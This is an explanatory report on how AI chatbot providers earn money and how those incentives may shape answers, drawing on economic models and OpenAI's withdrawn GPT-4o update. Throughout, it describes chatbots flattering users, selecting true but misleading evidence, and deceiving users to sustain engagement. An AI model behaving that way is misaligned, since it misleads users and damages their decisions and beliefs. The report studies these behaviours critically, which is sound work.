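# Commercial Incentives of AI Chatbots and Reliance on Them for Decisions

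## How chatbots earn money and what relying on them means

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever a user types. People consult chatbots about medicines, contracts, purchases, quarrels and computer code, and many act on the answers. Providers, the companies that train or operate chatbots, earn revenue from this use but seldom find out whether the advice was right, and often users do not either.

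Commercial incentives matter because the companies that earn money from chatbots also shape their answers. A company's interests match its users' if it earns more when they decide well, but may differ if it earns more when they enjoy the conversation, ask more questions or click on an advertisement. The harm this difference can do depends on what customers pay for and how heavily people rely on the answers to make decisions.

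### Where the revenue comes from

Chatbot providers earn money in several ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, usually with some limit on use. Customers on usage pricing pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, so longer questions and answers cost more. Advertisers pay to show messages to people who may be using the chatbot for free.

OpenAI does all of these. Eastmoney's *OpenAI广告业务上线约200天 年化营收规模突破10亿美元* (2026) lists its established lines as enterprise services, consumer subscriptions and a usage-priced API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Total revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Advertising on ChatGPT began only in February 2026, and by the end of August it was earning $1 billion a year at an annualized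 rate. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualized rate projects recent revenue over twelve months, so a shopping peak inflates it. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale study of the ads, which appear on the free and low-cost versions. Some people therefore pay OpenAI a fee and still see ads.

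Anthropic sells no advertising. The company applied in October 2026 to list its shares, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found that its registration statement listed only metered usage and subscriptions as sources of revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the amended version that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Most revenue seems to come from businesses. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the enterprise share at roughly 80% before the filing appeared, and expected usage pricing to replace subscriptions. The customer base is also concentrated. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*,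 and nearly half of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Google's earnings from chatbots are harder to measure because they come partly through its older businesses. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Of this, $63.35 billion came from "Google Search and other", mostly advertising, and $30.71 billion from cloud computing, including AI services for companies. None of these figures shows revenue from the Gemini app separately. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the app had reached a billion users and credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries for five years. An AI answer on a search page can thus earn Google money even when nobody pays for the answer.

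### What each kind of payment rewards

Some invented numbers make the differences easier to see. A subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 queries, each of which costs the provider 2 cents in computing. That comes to $6, and $14 remains. Suppose that 5% of subscribers cancel each month. This share is the churn, and the 95% who stay are the retention. If every subscriber is equally likely to cancel in any month, the average subscription lasts 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months, and a new subscriber is worth 20 × $14 = $280. With churn at 4% the average subscription lasts 25 months and is worth $350. (The sums leave out the cost of winning the subscriber and any discount for money that arrives later.)

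Suppose the provider changes the chatbot in a way that increases engagement, meaning that people use it more often or for longer. The subscriber now sends 400 queries a month instead of 300, which raises the monthly cost by $2 and leaves the provider $12. If churn stays at 5%, the subscriber's value falls from $280 to $240. If the extra use makes people less inclined to cancel and churn falls to 4%, the value rises to $300. The change breaks even at a churn of about 4.3%. With a flat fee, the provider therefore gains from retaining subscribers, and gains from extra use only to the extent that it improves retention.

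Under a flat fee, providers lose money on their heaviest users. The computing for 1,100 queries a month costs $22, more than the subscription brings in, which is one reason for providers to limit use. Rijo (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic warned investors about the effect of changing usage limits on customers.

Under usage pricing, by contrast, more use directly raises profit, even if it doesn't reduce cancellations. If the customer pays 5 cents per query and each query still costs the provider 2 cents, 300 queries a month leave $9 and 400 leave $12.

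| Payment | Queries a month | Monthly profit | Monthly churn | Profit over the customer's stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 flat fee | 300 | $14 | 5% | $280 |
| $20 flat fee | 300 | $14 | 4% | $350 |
| $20 flat fee | 400 | $12 | 5% | $240 |
| $20 flat fee | 400 | $12 | 4% | $300 |
| 5 cents a query | 300 | $9 | 5% | $180 |
| 5 cents a query | 400 | $12 | 5% | $240 |

Suppose the extra 100 queries come from a customer asking again because the answers were vague. Under the flat fee, the provider bears the cost of the repetition. Under usage pricing, it earns $3 more each month and stays ahead until annoyance raises churn from 5% to about 6.7%. Charging by the token creates the same incentive within a single answer, since a long-winded reply brings in more than a short one. Charging per finished task would make the provider bear the cost of padding, but the result would depend on who decides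 that a task is finished.

Business customers can resist padding because they see the bill and can compare it with the work done. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor, which Rijo singled out as one of the few concrete product claims in the document. A company that charges by usage would have little reason to advertise cheaper tasks unless its customers tracked their spending. The same pressure shows in the accounts. Nolan reported that price reductions and contractual discounts cut revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though revenue still grew by more than $5 billion because usage rose. It is much less clear whether household subscribers exert similar pressure.

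Advertising adds another party, whose payment depends on what the user does next. On ChatGPT, the advertisement usually follows the answer, and most advertisers pay per click or for a result such as a sale, according to Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026). Continuing the example, suppose a free user sends 300 queries, sees an advertisement after each, and clicks on 1% of them, at $3 per click. The three clicks earn $9 and the computing costs $6, leaving a profit of $3. Another hundred queries would add $1 to the profit. If the user clicked on 2% of the original 300 advertisements, the profit would rise from $3 to $12. Pricing by the click therefore gives the provider some reason to want more conversation and a far stronger reason to want conversations that bring the user close to a purchase. Evidence on sponsored answers, which a paying third party shapes or accompanies with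 its message, is needed to tell whether this incentive changes the answers themselves or only the advertisements beneath them.

A provider that sells both subscriptions and advertising has to balance the two. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this as a choice, for each query from a non-subscriber, between answering with an advertisement and answering without one. The computing cost is the same either way, so the immediate gain from the advertisement is the probability that the user engages with the answer multiplied by the expected advertising revenue. The provider weighs this gain against the effect on whether the user stays and subscribes. In the model, each ad-free answer that the user engages with adds to their accumulated good experience, which makes them more likely to stay and, above a certain level, to subscribe. Accumulated exposure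 to advertisements drives users away, but it also makes a subscription more attractive to those who stay.

The best policy is then to show an advertisement only when its immediate gain exceeds the long-term value of leaving it out. With the subscriber from the example, worth $280, an ad-free answer that raises the chance of an eventual subscription by one in ten thousand is worth 2.8 cents. An advertisement should therefore appear if its expected return is 5 cents, but not if it is 1 cent. Zhang and colleagues found that competition moves this cutoff towards ad-free answers, because dissatisfied users can switch to another provider. In their simulations, providers that advertised heavily earned more at first, then lost users and subscriptions, and could not fully recover by dropping the advertisements later. The researchers assumed that advertisements reduce retention, however, so the loss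 of users is partly built into the model, and the size of the effect in practice would have to be measured. The model also represents users as responding to the utility they get from an answer, with no separate measure of accuracy, so a wrong answer that pleases them counts as a good one.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains to investors that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. This duty gives directors room to turn down revenue, but it does not specify how much revenue they should give up for more accurate answers.

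### How revenue could reach the answers

No one writes a chatbot's answers in advance, so a provider that wanted to change them for commercial reasons would have to do so through training or by choosing which version to release.

A model is first trained to predict how text continues. The resulting system contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. The provider then has the model write several responses to the same request and gives each one a score, called the reward signal. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to produce whatever scored well, including features that nobody set out to reward. For example, if raters slightly prefer confident answers, the model's answers will sound more confident whether or not they become more accurate.

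The scores can come from people who compare two responses, a second model trained to predict such comparisons, users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. An automatic check can measure correctness, but none exists for most everyday advice. Raters and users score an answer by what they think of it when they read it, and they often have no way of knowing whether it is true.

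Once a provider has several versions of the model, it can choose between them with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares how they behave. Because the assignment is random, a difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the product. Suppose a million subscribers get version A and another million get version B, and over a month 5.0% of the first group and 4.9% of the second cancel. Chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.03 percentage points here, so the difference is probably real. On the earlier figures, it raises the value of a subscriber from $280 to nearly $286, or about $57 million across ten million subscribers. This gives the provider good reason to release version B, although the test did not measure which version gave better advice.

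Revenue can therefore influence answers even if no one makes profit part of the reward signal. Staff decide what raters should look for, how much weight the thumbs-up button carries, and which measurements can stop a release. Cancellations take months to show up, so it is tempting to use quicker measures, such as whether people come back the next day, which may be even less closely related to good advice. Finding out how far companies have yielded to these pressures would require their own records, including OpenAI's records of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew because the update flattered users.

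### Reliance, trust and sycophancy

A provider's incentives do little harm if nobody acts on the chatbot's answers. The following example introduces the distinctions needed to describe how people act on them. A man owns a twelve-year-old car that needs a $1,500 repair. He can pay for the repair, or sell the car and buy a newer one. He would enjoy a newer car, so his initial leaning, the choice he favours before consulting anyone, is to sell. He describes the car to a chatbot, which recommends the repair.

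Trust is a user's belief that the chatbot's answers are accurate and given in the user's interest. Reliance is letting those answers change a decision. A car owner may tell his friends that he would never trust a machine, yet book a repair because a chatbot recommended it. He is then relying on the chatbot without trusting it much. He may also find the recommendation credible and sell the car anyway. A survey that asks people whether they trust chatbots therefore measures something different from an experiment that records what they choose, and the results may disagree.

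People can rely on a chatbot too much or too little. If the chatbot overlooked the rust in the frame, the repair is a waste of money. The man has over-relied on the chatbot if he pays for the repair when his own judgement or a call to the mechanic would have served him better. If neither would have helped, he was unlucky rather than over-reliant. If the frame is sound and the repair is the better choice, he under-relies on the chatbot by dismissing its recommendation and selling, because its answer was right and better than his own. Appropriate reliance means following answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. A single decision cannot show whether someone does this. Someone who always follows the chatbot will seem to have good judgement as long as it is correct, so a fair test needs to include both right and wrong answers.

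Sycophancy is a shift in a chatbot's answer towards what the user already believes or wants, beyond what the evidence supports. If the man mentions that he likes a newer model and the chatbot now recommends selling, though nothing about the car or his finances has changed, that answer is sycophantic. A simple test is to submit the same facts twice with opposite leanings and see whether the recommendation follows the leaning. The test needs some care because what a person wants can be a legitimate reason for a different recommendation. If he says that he drives to night shifts and cannot risk a breakdown, the chatbot should take this into account. A friendly tone is not sycophantic in itself, and a sycophantic answer can still be correct if the user was already right.

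Agreement also makes reliance harder to observe. If the man was leaning towards selling his car and sold it after the chatbot agreed, the chatbot seems not to have changed his decision, though without its answer he might have called the mechanic and kept the car. Measuring his reliance would require comparing his decision with the one he would have made without the chatbot, and nobody can observe both for one person. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing groups.

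A satisfied user, an accurate answer and an accurate final judgement are different outcomes, though people easily confuse them. The man may be delighted with a recommendation to sell that costs him $4,000. He may get an accurate answer but find it tiresome and ignore it, so his judgement is no better. A wrong answer may also help him if he notices that it leaves out the rust, rings the mechanic and then decides correctly. Better answers should usually lead to better judgements, but how often they do depends on how people use them.

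Of the three, satisfaction is the easiest for a provider to observe across all its users, through ratings, return visits and renewals. The provider can test accuracy on questions with known answers. It mostly can't observe the final judgement, and customers vary enormously in their ability to make it. A software company that pays for Claude by the token can test the code and learn within minutes whether it works. The man with the car will probably never know what the other choice would have cost him, so when his subscription comes up for renewal, he has little to judge it by except how the conversation felt.

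## Economic models of what chatbots say and what users learn

Competition might still favour accurate chatbots if enough other customers can judge the advice they get, even though the man with the car can't. The philosopher Dan Williams argues this in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", an essay that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) dates to March 3, 2026.

Williams argues that social media platforms spread whatever holds people's attention and let audiences choose material that suits their biases, while AI companies compete to sell something useful. Roper, in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him as arguing that the pursuit of profit by putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" discourages partisan and misleading output, as do the legal and reputational risks of false answers. According to the news site Hvylya, Williams builds on Dylan Matthews's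 idea that chatbots are "epistemically converging", meaning that they bring people's views of reality closer together. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* argues that companies that rely on subscriptions will have to build trust to keep people paying.

The usual reply is that users often never learn whether the advice was right. Suppose a provider advertises a chatbot as 90% accurate, but it is only 80% accurate on one user's questions. She starts out thinking the two figures equally likely and will cancel once the odds are 19 to 1 that the lower one is true. Each wrong answer she discovers doubles those odds, and each right answer she confirms multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89. On average, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.044 for each answer she learns was right or wrong, so it takes about 66 such answers to reach ln 19 ≈ 2.94. A programmer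 who sends 300 queries a month and tests every result reaches 66 within a week. A user who sends as many queries but learns whether the answer was right for only 1% of them needs 22 months, which is longer than the 20 months that the average subscriber stays if 5% cancel each month.

Market discipline should therefore be strong for code and weak for most personal advice, unless people who test answers share their findings. Published test scores provide some of this information, but a high score in mathematics is little evidence that a chatbot answers tax questions well.

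In *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, however, Rock argues that chatbots may get worse for their users even as the technology improves, because investors will press companies to make them profitable. He cites Amazon as a precedent. He and his co-authors found that the most-clicked sponsored results there were often 17% more expensive than ordinary results and a third less relevant. Amazon shoppers click 14 times on average before buying, and each click gives the company another chance to show them an advertisement. Yet Rock also reports that Amazon's own shopping chatbot brought in $10 billion of extra sales by helping people find what they wanted. The pursuit of profit alone therefore doesn't determine whether a chatbot serves its users well, so it helps to look at what a provider gains from a given answer.

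### Why agreement can look like accuracy

A user who can't check an answer can still judge whether it sounds right. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that this sensible habit rewards sources for agreeing with their audience. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) explain this logic in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* to contrast it with their own model.

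Suppose the car owner thinks there is an 80% chance that the frame is sound. A perfectly informed source would call it sound 80% of the time. A source that reports honestly but is right only 70% of the time, whether the frame is sound or rusty, would call it sound 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. The better source is therefore more likely to say "sound". If the owner starts out thinking he is equally likely to be dealing with either source, he is right to raise his estimate of the chance that it is the perfect one to 0.8 ÷ 1.42, or 56%, when he hears "sound", and to lower it to 0.2 ÷ 0.58, or 34%, when he hears "rusty".

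The weaker source can improve its reputation by calling some rusty-looking frames sound. To report "sound" 80% of the time, as the perfect source does, it would have to change about 47% of its "rusty" findings. Its overall accuracy would rise from 70% to about 75%, because the man's expectation is right more often than the source is. But when the frame really is rusty, the source would report it only 37% of the time instead of 70%. A test of average accuracy would show an improvement, even though the source would give about half as many of the warnings that might change his mind.

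This result holds only if the question has two possible answers, one of them more likely beforehand, and the truth stays hidden. If the man ever finds rust in a frame the source called sound, he knows at once that the source isn't perfect.

His own judgement may also be biased. Cheng and Reshidi cite later work by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in which people judge a source's accuracy by how well it agrees with their own reasoning. Even a slight bias in that reasoning leads them to trust like-minded sources too much.

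### Looking as precise as advertised

Users often want an estimate rather than a verdict, and the company's incentive is then different. Cheng and Reshidi model a company that advertises its chatbot's best results, and a user who doesn't know whether the chatbot is equally good in the area she is asking about. The company only wants her to believe that the chatbot is as good as advertised, and gains nothing from agreement as such.

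Suppose the man asks what his car would sell for. He expects $4,000, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and has told the chatbot so. Measured in thousands of dollars, his prior belief has a variance of 1 and hence a precision of 1, since precision is one divided by the variance. The evidence available to the chatbot points to $6,000. How far an honest estimate should move towards that figure depends on how good the evidence is:

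weight on the evidence = precision of the evidence ÷ (precision of the prior + precision of the evidence)

If the chatbot were as good as advertised, its evidence would have a precision of 4 and a weight of 0.8, and it would answer $5,600. The evidence actually has a precision of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so the honest answer is $5,000. Cheng and Reshidi call these two weights the advertised precision and the domain precision.

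Across many such questions, the advertised chatbot's honest answers would have a variance of 0.8 around users' expectations, while the actual chatbot's honest answers have a variance of only 0.5. A less accurate chatbot should give answers closer to what users expect, so the smaller variance reveals that this chatbot is not the one advertised. Its answers also tend to be further from the truth, which has a variance of 0.5 around them, compared with 0.2 for the advertised chatbot.

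During training, the company sets a rule for turning the chatbot's assessment into an answer, since it can't consider each question as it comes in. The user knows the rule, and after each answer she updates the odds that the chatbot is as good as advertised. Sometimes she also checks the answer, which in the model reveals the exact truth. The company chooses the rule that maximizes the average logarithm of those odds. Cheng and Reshidi justify this aim by arguing that evidence accumulates as a user keeps asking questions and that she leaves once she is sufficiently convinced the chatbot falls short, so the company keeps her longest by giving her as little evidence of this as possible with each answer.

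The loss from each answer has three parts:

loss = mismatch + 0.29 × chance of a check + average of (chance of a check × distance moved² ÷ 0.4)

The mismatch measures how far the spread of the chatbot's answers departs from the advertised spread, and it counts even if nobody checks. It is 0.048 for honest answers in the example. The second part is the loss from being less precise than advertised. When the user checks, the truth is further from the answer than the advertised precision would lead her to expect, even though the answer was honest. The average fall in log odds is half of (2.5 − 1 − ln 2.5), or about 0.29, where 2.5 is the ratio of the variances 0.5 and 0.2. Odds of 1 to 1 would typically fall to about 0.75 to 1 after a single check. The third part penalises the company for moving answers away from the chatbot's own assessment, since a check will tend to expose that too.

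Suppose first that the user checks every answer with the same probability. The second part of the loss is then the same whatever the chatbot answers, so the company only needs to weigh the mismatch against the penalty for moving answers. It does best by multiplying every departure from the user's expectation by a constant greater than one. With no checks, the constant is the square root of 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.26, which reproduces the advertised spread exactly and raises the honest answer of $5,000 to $5,265. If the user checks everything, the constant falls to 1.09 and the answer to $5,093.

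| Rule for answering | Answer in the example | Loss if the user never checks | Loss if the user always checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $5,000 | 0.048 | 0.339 |
| Departures multiplied by 1.09 | $5,093 | 0.019 | 0.322 |
| Departures multiplied by 1.26 | $5,265 | 0 | 0.380 |

Cheng and Reshidi conclude that no pattern of checking makes honest answers optimal, because a very small stretch reduces the mismatch in proportion to its size, whereas the penalty grows with the square of its size. The conclusion is correct within the model, but the chatbot comes very close to honesty when the user checks everything against a demanding standard. If the company advertised a precision of 0.99, the paper's formula would give a stretch of about 1.01 under such checking, and the answer would be $5,010.

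People seldom check indiscriminately, though. The man might accept an estimate near $4,000 and ring a dealer only if the figure surprised him. The company still loses 0.29 from each check, but it can now avoid some checks by moving answers towards what he expects. Its need to imitate the advertised spread pushes answers the other way. An answer is sycophantic where the incentive to avoid checks is stronger. With weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the theorem guarantees some sycophantic answers if the man checks nearly every surprising estimate but fewer than about 19% of unsurprising ones, and if his rate of checking rises steeply enough between the two.

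The inward pull is easiest to see when the advertised precision is close to perfect. The mismatch then hardly matters, and the company simply picks the answer with the lowest value of

chance of a check × (0.5 + distance moved²)

Suppose the man checks 20% of the answers that match his expectation, plus 10 percentage points for each $1,000 by which an answer differs from it. The honest answer of $5,000 has a 30% chance of being checked, so its total is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.150. An answer of $4,913 lowers the chance to 29.1% and the total to 0.148, the lowest of any answer. This small shift of $87 would be larger if the chance of a check rose more steeply with the difference.

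Cheng and Reshidi use a more dramatic example, with a domain precision of 0.3 and an advertised precision of 0.97, so that a check lowers the log odds by 9.6 and practically settles the question. If the user checks a quarter of all answers at random, the chatbot exaggerates by 19%. If instead her checking rises from nothing to a quarter as answers become more surprising, the chatbot is sycophantic in about 85% of its assessments and exaggerates only the most surprising ones. She checks less in total in the second case, but the direction of the distortion depends on which answers she checks.

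The model also predicts differences between topics. Sycophancy becomes more common when the advertised precision rises while actual performance stays the same. It fades when the chatbot is nearly as good as advertised. It also fades when the chatbot has almost no information, because its honest answers would then cluster so tightly around users' expectations that the company has to spread them out. The size of the gap between advertising and performance is therefore not a reliable indicator of how common sycophancy will be. Cheng and Reshidi point to tests by Çelebi and colleagues (2026), in which models adopted a user's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. This result fits the theory, but also the simpler explanation that a model adopts users' answers more readily where its own knowledge is weaker.

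The model assumes, rather than derives, how users check answers. Checking surprising answers more can be rational when acting on them puts more at stake, but whether people do this, and how sharply their checking rises with surprise, is an empirical question. The model also makes the doubtful assumption that subscribers know the company's rule for answering and update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Its most useful practical lesson, which holds despite these doubts, is that a company could profit from sycophancy even after removing all user approval from the reward signal, if its customers checked unexpected answers most closely.

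### Rewards that arrive before the outcome

Checking a chatbot's advice can make the chatbot more reliable only if the results affect how the company trains it. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) starts from the observation that the results often can't affect training. A human consultant may care how a project turns out because a success looks good on a résumé. A chatbot's reward can depend only on the conversation and the facts, because the system doesn't observe the outcome. The company may therefore end up rewarding advice that seems helpful at the time.

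Their numerical example fits the car owner. He can keep his old car, which is worth 0 to him, or buy a newer one. The newer car is worth 2 if its engine and frame are both sound and −1 otherwise. Each part has an even chance of being sound, independently of the other. Without advice he should keep the old car, because the newer one is worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25 on average.

The chatbot knows the condition of both parts but can mention only one, and it may not lie. Its score is the improvement in the man's expected result, calculated when he hears the fact and averaged over the possible conditions of the part it left out. Learning that the engine is sound appears to raise the value of the newer car to ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, so this fact scores 0.5. Learning that the engine is faulty does not change his choice, so it scores 0. The chatbot will therefore mention a sound part whenever there is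 one.

Good news then means only that at least one of the two parts works. Three combinations remain, and the car is good in only one of them, so its expected value is ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0. A buyer who understands how the chatbot works gains nothing from it, even though it never says anything false. If he takes the fact at face value, he buys a car that he believes has an expected value of 0.5, when its expected value is 0.

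The same rules allow far better advice. The table adds two other ways of choosing which fact to mention, on the assumption that the man understands each one.

| Fact the chatbot mentions | Chance of good news | Value of the car after good news | Average gain to the buyer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound part if there is one | ¾ | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Either part at random | ½ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
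| A faulty part if there is one | ¼ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Mentioning faults first gives the man everything he could have learned from a full inspection, yet it gets the lowest score, and the score ranks the three methods in reverse order of merit. This happens because a warning earns credit only if it changes the man's choice, and in the example he was going to keep his old car anyway. Had he been about to buy, the warning would have earned credit. The score therefore favours advice that changes what people do. Immorlica and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are only after they have acted, which would remove this distortion if users could tell by then how things had gone.

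*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026), an early-stage analysis of emotional-support chatbots, assumes that a chatbot's maker gains from engagement rather than perceived helpfulness. In the model, the chatbot has accurate information about whether a user needs support, and the user keeps talking only if the probability that they need it reaches some threshold. If that probability starts at 30% and the threshold is 50%, the maker does best with a chatbot that tells everyone who needs support that they need it, and also tells 43% of those who don't. Exactly half of the users who receive this message need support, which is just enough to keep them talking. As a result, 60% of users keep talking, twice the share who need support. If users required a probability of 75%, the chatbot could mislead only 14% of those who don't need support, so sceptical users get more truthful messages.

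Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception doesn't make users worse off. In the example, the user is no worse off than if he had never asked, since his expected payoff is 0.35 with or without the chatbot's messages. But under the model's payoffs, a chatbot that always told the truth would have given him 0.5, so the maker has turned the entire benefit of the information into engagement. The result depends on the maker being rewarded only for engagement, with no later penalty when users find out that the chatbot misled them.

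### Competition under different payments

Williams argues that a provider whose chatbot serves its users badly will lose them to rivals. The advertising-or-subscription model of Zhang and colleagues formalizes this pressure. For each query, the user either engages with the answer, which has utility v, or goes elsewhere, which has utility w. The probability of engaging is eᵛ ÷ (eᵛ + eʷ). If v is 1 and w is 0, the user engages 73% of the time. If a rival improves until w is also 1, the figure falls to 50%. An advertisement that brings in 5 cents per engaged user then earns an average of 2.5 cents per query instead of 3.7, so the provider has less reason to risk driving users away with it.

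Competition limits advertising in this model because users dislike advertisements and can see them. But tougher competition can make flattery more valuable. Suppose that a flattering but wrong answer feels worth 1.5 to users, while the accurate one feels worth 1. Flattery then raises engagement from 73% to 82% against the weak rival, a gain of about 9 percentage points, and from 50% to 62% against the strong rival, a gain of 12 points. Zhang and colleagues don't study flattery, but their equations allow this outcome.

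Two other features of the model limit its conclusions about market discipline. First, subscriptions never end in the main analysis, so rivals put pressure only on the free service. An appendix allows subscribers to cancel without changing the main results, though the value of accuracy would still depend on whether errors lead them to cancel. Second, the provider has the strongest reason to spare users advertisements when they are close to subscribing, particularly if the subscription is expensive or free use is costly to provide. The quality of the free service may therefore depend on how likely a user is to subscribe.

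Pricing by the token also ties revenue to accuracy. Suppose that every attempt at a task uses the same number of tokens and succeeds with probability q, regardless of earlier attempts. A customer who can test the result asks again until it works, which takes 1 ÷ q attempts on average. That is 2 if q is 0.5 and 1.25 if q is 0.8. Revenue per task is therefore 37.5% lower with the more accurate model, and the provider needs 60% more tasks to make up the difference.

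On its own, this is an incentive to keep a model mediocre, but customers who test results and track their spending would take their work elsewhere. Anthropic reported a 40% cut in cost per task for Claude Opus 5.5, so customers would have to run two-thirds more tasks for revenue from that work to stay the same.

A customer who can't test the result asks once and stops, whether the answer was right or wrong. Revenue then depends on length and not on q, so nothing offsets the incentive to pad answers. Padding could be profitable even under a flat fee, despite the extra computing, if subscribers took length for thoroughness. The outcomes in this comparison depend on whether the customer can recognise success, which also determined how quickly the programmer and the casual user could discover that their chatbot fell short of its advertising.

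### How repeated agreement can produce false beliefs

The models so far treat answers one at a time. In a long conversation, each answer can change what the user says next, and a sycophantic chatbot then responds to the changed opinion. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, within weeks of talking with a chatbot, that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 such cases.

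The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. The claim is true, but she starts out only 50% sure of it. In each round she says the claim is true or false, at random, with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just given, even if it must invent evidence. The chatbot is sycophantic in a fixed share of rounds, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. For each share, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure the claim was false.

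The user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, given her assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Each message therefore multiplies or divides her odds on the falsehood by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and 12 more messages for it than against it are enough to make her over 99% confident that it is true. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of those with one that is always sycophantic, because the evidence she gets then favors whichever opinion she formed early on. The rate was significantly above the impartial baseline even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds.

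Invented evidence can mislead people without any sycophancy, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random. It produced false certainty too, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every setting. The sycophantic chatbot does so more often because its messages respond to what the user believes, which creates a tipping point that random invention lacks. If half the messages are sycophantic, a user who becomes more than 60% confident in the falsehood will, on average, hear more evidence for it than against it.

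Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth helps only partly, because it can still mislead by selecting evidence, like the chatbot that mentions only the sound part of a car. When there are two pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one supports the falsehood 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a piece chosen at random. A chatbot that always looks for true but agreeable evidence will therefore tend to push the user further into error once her confidence in the falsehood passes about 71%. In the simulations, truthful sycophancy led to fewer spirals than inventing evidence did, but it still raised their number significantly, again from the 10% setting upwards.

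The researchers then warned the user. She knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its messages, but has to estimate how often this one does so as the conversation goes on. The warning made spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy. If the chatbot is sycophantic most of the time, she notices that it keeps agreeing with her and discounts what it tells her, so her belief stays close to 50%. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect, and spirals remained significantly more common than the baseline at levels between 10% and 50%. When Chandra and colleagues combined the warning with a truthful chatbot, sycophancy still had a significant effect at levels of 20% and above. Truthful sycophancy was more effective than the untruthful kind on warned users, probably because selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

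These results differ greatly in size, although the paper's title makes them sound alike. The unwarned user reasons flawlessly from a false assumption about her source, and in the worst case she ends up deluded half the time. The warned user describes her source correctly, so a general property of Bayesian updating limits how often she is deluded. Starting from even odds, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most once in 99 conversations, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy that she thought possible. But even a small increase matters at the scale of a commercial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

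Real users may do worse than an ideal user who has been warned. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued to spiral. On the other hand, Conlon and Schwardmann, whom Cheng and Reshidi cite, found that sycophantic AI advice made people's choices less polarised on average, while the simulated conversations drive people with the same starting point towards opposite extremes.

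The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, and the result depends heavily on this isolation. One outside source she knows is right 95% of the time would multiply her odds by 19, enough to cancel about seven of the chatbot's messages.

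## What company records show about training and releasing chatbots

The economic models do not explain how a company chooses one way for its chatbot to answer over another. Some of the best evidence comes from an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. The update made the chatbot flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two explanations, and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

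### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For these updates, staff often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model. Several reward signals, each with its own weight, scored the model's responses on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them.

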